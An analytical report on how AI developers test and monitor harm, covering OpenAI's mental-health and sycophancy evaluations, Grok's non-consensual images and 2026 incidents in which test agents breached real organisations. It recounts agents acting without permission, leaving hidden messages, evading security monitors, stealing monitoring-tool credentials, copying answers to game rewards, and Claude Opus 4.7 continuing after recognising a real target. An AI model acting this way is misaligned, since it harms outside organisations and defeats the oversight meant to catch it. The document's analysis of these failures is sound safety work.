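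OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B test results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update even without a sycophancy score. But OpenAI did not specify how strong such doubts must be or who decides, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps the promise.

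### Reports of harm and lawsuits

OpenAI received the first warnings about ChatGPT's effect on some users before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore had no release test for emotional reliance and no count of users in distress.

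Some employees had worried about emotional dependence much earlier. In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

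The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases are a good reason to investigate the conversations, but we can't tell from them how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. The reporters were looking for such cases, and some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot.

One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and eventually gave him instructions for a method. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, and by November the company faced five such suits. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI is legally responsible for these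 deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility in response to a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*.

OpenAI already tested its models for self-harm risk. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. It also acknowledged that these safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that a model that first recommended a hotline might, after many messages, give an answer it should have refused. The failure described in the Raine case therefore looks more like a badly measured harm than an unmeasured one, because a safeguard that weakens in long conversations could still score well on a test of short ones.

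OpenAI said that its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. As an example of what they could miss, it described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage him by asking curious questions. A self-harm filter would be unlikely to flag the conversation, because the user doesn't want to hurt himself.

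### Testing the August model in October

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and claimed significant advances in minimising sycophancy. It also said the model was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Two months later, it published results from two new tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The "mental health" test covers replies to users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The "emotional reliance" test covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August version, so the company ran them on it later. The table gives the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

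| Category | August version | October version | Tested at the August launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | No |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | No |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | Yes |
| Self-harm: user seeks instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | Yes |

The August version broke the rules in about 73% of the mental health cases and 49% of the emotional reliance cases, compared with 13% and 20% in the two self-harm categories. Its lowest score in any older category was 0.653, for threats and harassment. These results are consistent with developers mostly fixing what they measure. OpenAI had been training and testing its models on self-harm for years, and the August version scored much better there than on mental health and emotional reliance, which had no release test.

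But OpenAI built its tests from difficult cases in which existing models had not given ideal replies. That choice partly explains the August version's low score, and the score does not mean that ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 73% of users with signs of psychosis. The self-harm tests also use difficult cases, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they are equally difficult, so the choice of prompts may explain part of the gap between categories.

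The same selection can exaggerate an improvement. If two models are equally safe overall but fail in different situations, the second will score better on a test built from the first one's failures. Some of the October version's gain could come from this effect, although it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.273 to 0.926.

Another language model graded the replies using OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI had also written detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used both to train the October version and to track its performance. High scores therefore show that the model learned to follow OpenAI's rules, and users benefit only to the extent that those rules are right.

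OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the October version than from GPT-4o in conversations about mental health, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance and 52% fewer in those about self-harm. OpenAI estimated that bad replies in live traffic fell by 65% for mental health and 80% for emotional reliance compared with the August version. On the new automated tests, they fell by about 90% and 95%. The automated tests showed the largest improvement, but the clinicians' figures are not directly comparable with the others because the clinicians used an older model for comparison and judged a broader question, whether a reply was desirable.

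Clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each rejected a fifth at random would agree 68% of the time. The tests can still be useful, since some replies are plainly dangerous, but the disagreement makes small differences between high scores hard to interpret. A model that moves from 0.95 to 0.97 follows OpenAI's rules more closely, but the clinicians those rules rely on may disagree about the replies that changed.

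### How many people showed signs of distress

OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of each problem in a given week. The approximate numbers of people in the last column are based on Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
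| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These figures count possible signs of distress, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them considerably. Because these signs are rare, false alarms could make up much of the total. If the detector wrongly flagged two users in every 10,000, it would add 160,000 people to the count. The estimates can also be too low, because a user who talks to ChatGPT every evening instead of seeing his friends may never write a message that shows attachment. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating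 the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI was counting those who showed signs in a particular week.

The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have some with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT may have given some of them good advice. Estimating how many received a bad reply also requires the failure rate in these conversations. OpenAI published only the percentage by which that rate fell, and a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

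Even so, the estimates let the company make decisions it couldn't have made in March, when it had only a few strange emails. By October, it had estimates of how many users were affected, a definition of a bad reply and a test that could show whether a new model was worse. It added both new tests to its standard checks for future models.

### What later models scored

In November 2025, GPT-5.1 became the first model to go through the expanded checks. It came in two forms, Instant for quick conversation and Thinking for harder problems. OpenAI released Instant even though the company's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that it scored lower than its October predecessor on both tests.

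The table tracks the tests through April 2026. The number in brackets is the previous model's score from the same system card. This is the fairest comparison because OpenAI sometimes changes its tests.

| Model | Type of test | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Last reply in a fixed conversation | 0.883 (0.944) | 0.945 (0.986) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Last reply in a fixed conversation | 0.684 (0.466) | 0.785 (0.812) |
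| GPT-5.2 Instant | Last reply in a fixed conversation | 0.995 (0.883) | 0.938 (0.945) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Last reply in a fixed conversation | 0.915 (0.684) | 0.955 (0.785) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | All replies to a simulated user | 0.985 (1.000) | 0.992 (0.952) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | All replies to a simulated user | 0.985 (0.975) | 0.985 (0.953) |
| GPT-5.5 | All replies to a simulated user | 0.981 (0.985) | 0.981 (0.985) |

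On these difficult cases, GPT-5.1 Instant's rate of unsafe replies roughly doubled for mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled for emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%, though OpenAI described the results as slight regressions. OpenAI also measured bad replies during A/B testing and found that results improved slightly for mental health and got worse for emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. This was a better use of A/B testing than in April because OpenAI was now looking for harm as well as approval. But bad replies are so rare that a small test may contain only a few.

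Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The following month, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its earlier chat model. The timing is consistent with a trade-off between warmth and safety, but OpenAI has not said that such a trade-off caused the lower scores.

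The GPT-5.1 card also includes new scores for the August model of 0.251 for mental health and 0.688 for emotional reliance. Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had published an emotional reliance score of 0.507 for the same model. It had warned that the new tests might change, and a difference this large suggests that the test or its grading had changed. Comparing scores from different cards can therefore be misleading.

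A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that both versions of GPT-5.2 scored much better on mental health, and that the Thinking version also improved on emotional reliance. OpenAI highlighted these gains in areas where GPT-5.1 had done worse. The tests seem to have helped the company decide what to fix in GPT-5.2, even though they had not stopped the release of GPT-5.1.

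In March 2026, OpenAI replaced the fixed conversations with simulated ones because models had begun to reach the top of the older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the new method, in which a simulated user responds to the model and the grader checks every reply. This is closer to ordinary use and can catch a safeguard that weakens over a long exchange. But the score is now the share of replies that follow the rules. If each reply independently had a 1.5% chance of breaking them, about 26% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply. The true share is probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations, but many conversations could still have problems even with a score of 0.985.

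GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower on self-harm than its predecessor in both the fixed test (0.895 against 0.923) and the simulated one (0.911 against 0.920). OpenAI released the model after online testing showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the results differed. The next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, improved on all three simulated tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also provides estimates for ordinary traffic, which the October 2025 addendum lacked. OpenAI forecast 9.6 rule-breaking replies per 100,000 for emotional reliance and 2.7 for mental health, without accounting for any filters outside the model. It calls these estimates imperfect, partly because traffic changes over time, and uses them mainly to check whether a new model is markedly worse than the last.

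The largest fall in a simulated self-harm score came with GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score drops from 0.977 to 0.937, so the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 2.3% to 6.3%. OpenAI lists the result without discussing it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement on the three simulated tests and noted that they check only for policy violations. A reply that gives a helpline number and ends the conversation, for instance, can obey every rule and still be of little use to someone in distress.

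OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows that the company still uses difficult cases from real traffic. OpenAI says that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all its safety evaluations. Emotional reliance is also one of six categories in a set of tests for users under 18, and Astra improved on all six. But OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test cases change. Readers therefore can't use the published figures to reliably compare Astra with the August 2025 model.

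OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, but none of the system cards from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may run the tests without publishing the results.

In its discussion of these results, OpenAI does not mention delaying any release because of a mental health or emotional reliance score. This is only weak evidence that no delay happened, because if OpenAI retrained a failing model before release, the system card may report only the final score. The cards do show that a decline from one model to the next is not enough to stop a launch.

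### Would a sycophancy test have stopped the launch?

A test would probably have detected the flattery in the April update. Users noticed it almost at once, so it was common enough for a small set of prompts to reveal. OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions to assess a few hundred bad business plans and compared how many each praised. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

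However, the comparison might have understated the problem, because the March version was already sycophantic and the April version could have looked only somewhat worse. A fixed limit on flattery would have avoided this, but OpenAI would have had to choose the limit, and the March version might have exceeded it too. OpenAI later chose not to return to a version from before March, accepting some sycophancy to keep the gains in maths and coding.

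Even a clear result on a sycophancy test might not have blocked the release. OpenAI mostly just tracked the results of its existing tests for deception and invented facts, and it might have done the same with this one. Managers would then have had to weigh a bad score against good A/B results, much as they weighed the testers' doubts. A score would have been harder to dismiss than those doubts, especially if it showed a sharp rise in sycophancy. The quick rollback suggests that OpenAI was willing to act on strong evidence, though by then it was also facing public ridicule. OpenAI later released models with lower scores, which is a reason for doubt, but most of those declines were small and started from high scores, so they don't show how the company would respond to a large one.

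A launch-blocking test with a sensible limit would probably have stopped the April update, but a test that OpenAI only tracked might not have. The company could also have stopped the update without a test by giving its testers' judgement more weight, as it later promised to do.

Stopping the update would have prevented only part of the harm that people later reported. The April version was in general use for less than a week, but Adam Raine's conversations about suicide and the strange emails to Altman began in March. To protect those users, OpenAI would have needed to test earlier versions and long conversations too. It would also have needed a separate test for emotional reliance, because a lonely user can come to talk only to a chatbot even if it criticizes her ideas.

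## Where has harm occurred that no monitoring covered?

OpenAI estimates user distress from ChatGPT conversations that it can store and search. Many harms don't appear in such conversations. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, with no customer involved, and strangers used an image tool to create undressed images of women who had never used it. In other cases, the developer had no records to search, or it found a warning sign and did not disclose it.

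### Agents in tests and internal runs

An agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps using software tools, for example by browsing the web or running code. Developers test how well an agent can hack by asking it to break into simulated systems. They usually switch off some safeguards first, because refusals would hide what the agent can do. In 2026, several agents reached real systems during these tests and other internal runs. None of the four cases in the table involved a product in use.

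| Case | Type of run | Event | Developer knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models and three organisations | Cybersecurity tests with an outside vendor | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Cybersecurity test with the same vendor | May | July | 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Internal test of research ability | 18 June | 11 August | 19 September or later |
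| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Internal cybersecurity test | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it published a security notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own internal systems on 19 July. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

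Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI deserves for detecting the breach. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI found the breach of its own network without help but about a week late.

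OpenAI also had earlier warnings, according to its technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

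So monitoring did cover part of this run, and the failure in June was one of judgement. Outsiders cannot easily judge how reasonable the decision was at the time. OpenAI commissioned an independent review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Both warnings fall outside that period, so OpenAI's own report is the main public account of how it handled them.

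The independent review found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. If an agent can evade a detector, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing happened.

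OpenAI's training reward may have contributed to the behaviour because it measured whether an agent completed its task, but not how. OpenAI's investigation found that agents sometimes earned this reward after getting around the limits of their environment. In one case, an agent received full credit after copying the answer it was supposed to work out.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that is meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the run automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. The automatic pause helps when nobody responds, but it might not have changed what happened on 27 June, when staff responded and decided to carry on.

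#### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer to surface. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research public spending on medicine. The agent gained access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

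TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the agency. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI then sent its notification to an inbox for security tips from the public, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, and staff found it in a routine check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. The government has since set up a taskforce and reviewed how its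 agencies handle such incidents.

OpenAI found the breach itself. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched what it described as billions of past evaluation and training runs for misaligned activity, meaning actions the company had not intended. It had kept the evidence since June but apparently had no routine check that would have flagged this run. Services Australia began its own investigation only after reading the email.

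#### One vendor and four developers

Anthropic also found its incidents by reviewing old records. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic noticed suspicious transcripts and halted its cybersecurity evaluations. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April, at least twelve weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

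Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, which is a reason to search every transcript automatically. Anthropic has promised stronger transcript monitoring and better tools for investigating what it finds.

Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error involving Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It eventually recognised that the system was probably real and continued anyway. Two of the affected organisations had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

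Google's test in May used the same vendor and had a similar fault. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google says it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation. Google told the three affected companies but made no public statement until September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story. Google reasoned that because Gemini had stopped by itself in every case, the behaviour was not misalignment and didn't call for disclosure.

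Irregular now says the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of one issue, and that it told the developers in late July. The attack on Hugging Face was separate and began in OpenAI's own test environment. The dates don't fully match. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places the incidents in May, but Anthropic's earliest was in April, and Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July.

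Constantin argues that one badly configured environment is a problem of managing suppliers, and less alarming than four companies losing control of four models. This is a fair correction to the headlines, which for weeks had presented the incidents as unrelated. But a configuration error can't explain why the models behaved differently after the same kind of mistake. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while another Anthropic model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

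Repairing the environments would not prevent every incident of this kind either. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic later simulated one of its own incidents and tested two newer models in the simulation. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company called concerning. They took those actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not predict their behaviour on a real network.

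Anthropic has also changed its rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

All of these runs fell between pre-deployment evaluation and post-deployment monitoring. The evaluations themselves could harm people outside the company, but there were no customers to monitor, and the developers had often switched off the protections that customers would have had.

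### People who are not users

Most chatbot monitoring checks for harm to the user or for signs that the user intends harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to put her in a bikini or see-through clothing. Grok posted the altered picture as a public reply. The user got what he wanted, so the exchange would have counted as a success in a satisfaction rating, which the woman could not give because she had not sent the prompt.

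Victims and journalists noticed the sexualised images within days, and outsiders produced the first public estimates of their number. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower count over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

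The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The campaign group also did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people, so 3 million is not a count of victims. But the two estimates are close enough to show that the problem was enormous, and xAI would have found it with a far smaller sample.

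On 9 January, xAI limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, often after the reporters had said that the person in the picture did not consent.

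xAI had published safety metrics, but they covered other risks. Its model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, reported on refusal of harmful requests, resistance to attempts to hijack the model, honesty, sycophancy, and knowledge that could help someone build weapons. It did not report how often an image tool would undress a real person. Non-consensual intimate imagery was a well-known harm by then, and a test would have been simple to design. xAI could have commissioned photographs of consenting adults, submitted a few hundred requests to undress them and counted how many Grok carried out.

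Regular reporting on this kind of misuse is still rare. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviewed what 13 organisations publish, found that providers report child sexual abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

### Languages other than English

A developer can monitor every conversation and still miss harm if its tests and detectors work less well in some languages. Suppose 98% of risky requests to a model are in English and the rest are in Swahili, and the model gives harmful replies to 1% of the English ones and 6% of the Swahili ones. The overall rate is 1.1%, close to the English rate. The developer would have to separate the results by language to see that risky requests in Swahili get harmful replies six times as often.

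In an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government testers from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and South Korea evaluated two open-weight models in ten languages, among them English, Mandarin, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and their effectiveness also varied by type of harm.

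The exercise also found that automated judges agreed with human reviewers more in some languages than in others. Developers use similar judges to search live traffic. If a detector catches 90% of harmful replies in English and 45% in Telugu, harm in Telugu will look half as common, relative to English, as it really is. A developer that compared only flagged replies might conclude that its Telugu users needed less attention.

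The comparison covered two models that anyone can download, so it doesn't give failure rates for the leading commercial chatbots. Translated prompts also leave out requests specific to one place, such as those that use slang for a local drug or an insult aimed at a local minority. Testers would need native speakers to write those from scratch.

### Places the developer cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI found some of their incidents months later because they had kept the transcripts. People who download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, can run it without sending anything back to the developer, who then has no transcripts to search. They can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies.

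Image models provided an early example. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Offenders favoured openly available models, which they could run and modify at home. The developers had no logs of these images, and the charity could count only images shared on a forum its analysts could reach.

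Grok's images were easier to study because most of those researchers counted were posted publicly. If users had made the same images on their own computers and shared them by phone within a school, nobody could have drawn a random sample.

Partnership on AI found that providers hosting their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, but that practical difficulties limit reporting on the impact of open models. As hosting companies report more thoroughly, open models may therefore look safer than hosted ones only because fewer of the open models' harms are recorded. Lack of oversight also has benefits. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from an open-weight model, which a company can use on sensitive security records without sending them elsewhere.

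Some business customers of hosted models arrange for the provider not to keep their prompts and replies, and a hospital or law firm may have good reason to. The provider can still run an automated filter while the model is answering, but it can't go back to the conversations later with a better detector or a new question, so a review like Anthropic's search of 141,006 transcripts would be impossible. If the filter doesn't check for emotional reliance today, the provider will never learn how common it was among these customers' users.

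When a company builds an application on another developer's model, the evidence of harm is divided between them. Suppose a start-up uses a developer's model to run a companion app. The developer may see the messages but not know that many of the users are 14, or that one has stopped going to school. The start-up may know its users' ages and how many hours they spend in the app, but have no psychiatrists to review the conversations. Neither company has enough information to recognise the harm on its own.

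A developer could require the start-up to report complaints, injuries and the ages of its users as a condition of access. This would be cheaper than monitoring every conversation and would intrude less on privacy, but it would depend on the start-up reporting problems that might lead the developer to end its access.

### Detection without action

In some cases, harm occurs even though monitoring detected warning signs. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Automated tools and human reviewers had identified conversations about gun violence. Some employees had argued for telling the police, but OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

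OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had considered a referral but had not identified credible or imminent planning. It also said that referring people too readily could harm them, for example if officers arrived unannounced at a young person's home, and would intrude on users' privacy.

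These are serious objections because attackers are rare. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of them belong to people who will later attack someone. If it reported every ban, the police would receive 2,000 reports for each attacker. Many of the others would concern novelists, angry teenagers or people with distressing thoughts they would never act on.

But requiring a threat to be imminent before making a referral fits poorly with this kind of monitoring. OpenAI banned the account about eight months before the attack. Early detection gives other people more time to step in, but under this rule it also made a referral less likely. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor the attacker through that account, and the risk remained. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released a name.

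Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, method and time before the company could treat a threat as credible. It said it would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, so a report might have added little, or it might have changed their assessment. The new criteria will produce more false alarms. To judge whether the criteria work, OpenAI would need to publish how many accounts it refers to the police and ask them how many of those reports proved useful.

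### The cases nobody hears about

Most of the agent incidents became public through events that began outside the companies responsible. Hugging Face's notice led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert that weekend, Anthropic might have had no reason to search in July, and the two organisations that had noticed nothing might still not know about the incidents.

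Volunteers noticed another case. Fortune (2026) describes a report by outside researchers on AI agents that had been writing pages on a German wiki. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses connected with the company. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but it rests on account names and visitor records. Agents that left messages on a busier site, or under ordinary names, might have gone unnoticed.

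Known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. Suppose agents cause 40 incidents in a year and outsiders notice 10% of them, so the public learns of four. The next year agents cause 20, but after the publicity outsiders notice 40%, so the public learns of eight. Reported incidents would have doubled even though the actual number fell by half. The run of disclosures between July and September 2026 partly reflects more searching, and most of the incidents disclosed had happened weeks or months earlier.

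Even when a company knows about an incident, the public may not. Google had known about its incidents for about seven weeks when a newspaper reported them. Partnership on AI found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents, but that broader harms to users and society are often overlooked. Security incidents are easier to detect and report because many organisations employ people to watch for intruders and there are established ways to warn others. When a man gradually stops seeing his friends, nobody like Hugging Face's security team is watching, and his family may never connect the change with a chatbot.

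A commentary on one of Anthropic's publications, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The disclosure led to a less favourable assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for a past period. Outsiders could not have seen the gap, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic went back and checked.

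## What do studies of real conversations find that tests miss?

People who write tests have to think of a harm before they can write prompts for it. A developer that keeps its users' conversations can search them for harms it did not expect, but the conversations are private and there are too many for staff to read. Anthropic has language models summarise them and shows its analysts descriptions of large groups of conversations. Other researchers have collected complete chat histories from volunteers, or followed people who agreed to use a chatbot in an experiment.

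### How Clio analyses private conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's tool for this work. It operates in five steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software records simple features such as the number of turns.
2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the conversations into groups and discards any group with too few conversations or user accounts.
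3. A model looks at a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description could identify a person or a small organisation.
5. A model arranges the remaining groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings, and analysts browse the result as a map or a tree.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

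To check Clio's results, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category, out of 20 broad ones. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about dangerous or unethical topics. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions. They estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

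Clio can find misuse that no test of single replies would catch. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

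### What the summaries leave out

Analysts must choose the questions in Clio's first step, even though they don't need to give it a list of harms. Suppose the woman from the first section, who stopped answering her friends' calls, asks for help turning down an invitation. If the question is what task the user wants done, the answer will be something like "write a polite refusal", and Clio will group her conversation with thousands of others about etiquette. Her isolation would show up only if the analysts had asked about users' relationships.

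The minimum group size protects privacy by removing rare cases, which may include the most serious ones. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off this minimum and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that even then, Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. They also warn that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

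When the researchers checked 200 summaries by hand, 96% were accurate. The main error was omitting some requests from long conversations that covered several topics. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about everything in her life is likely to have that kind of conversation.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

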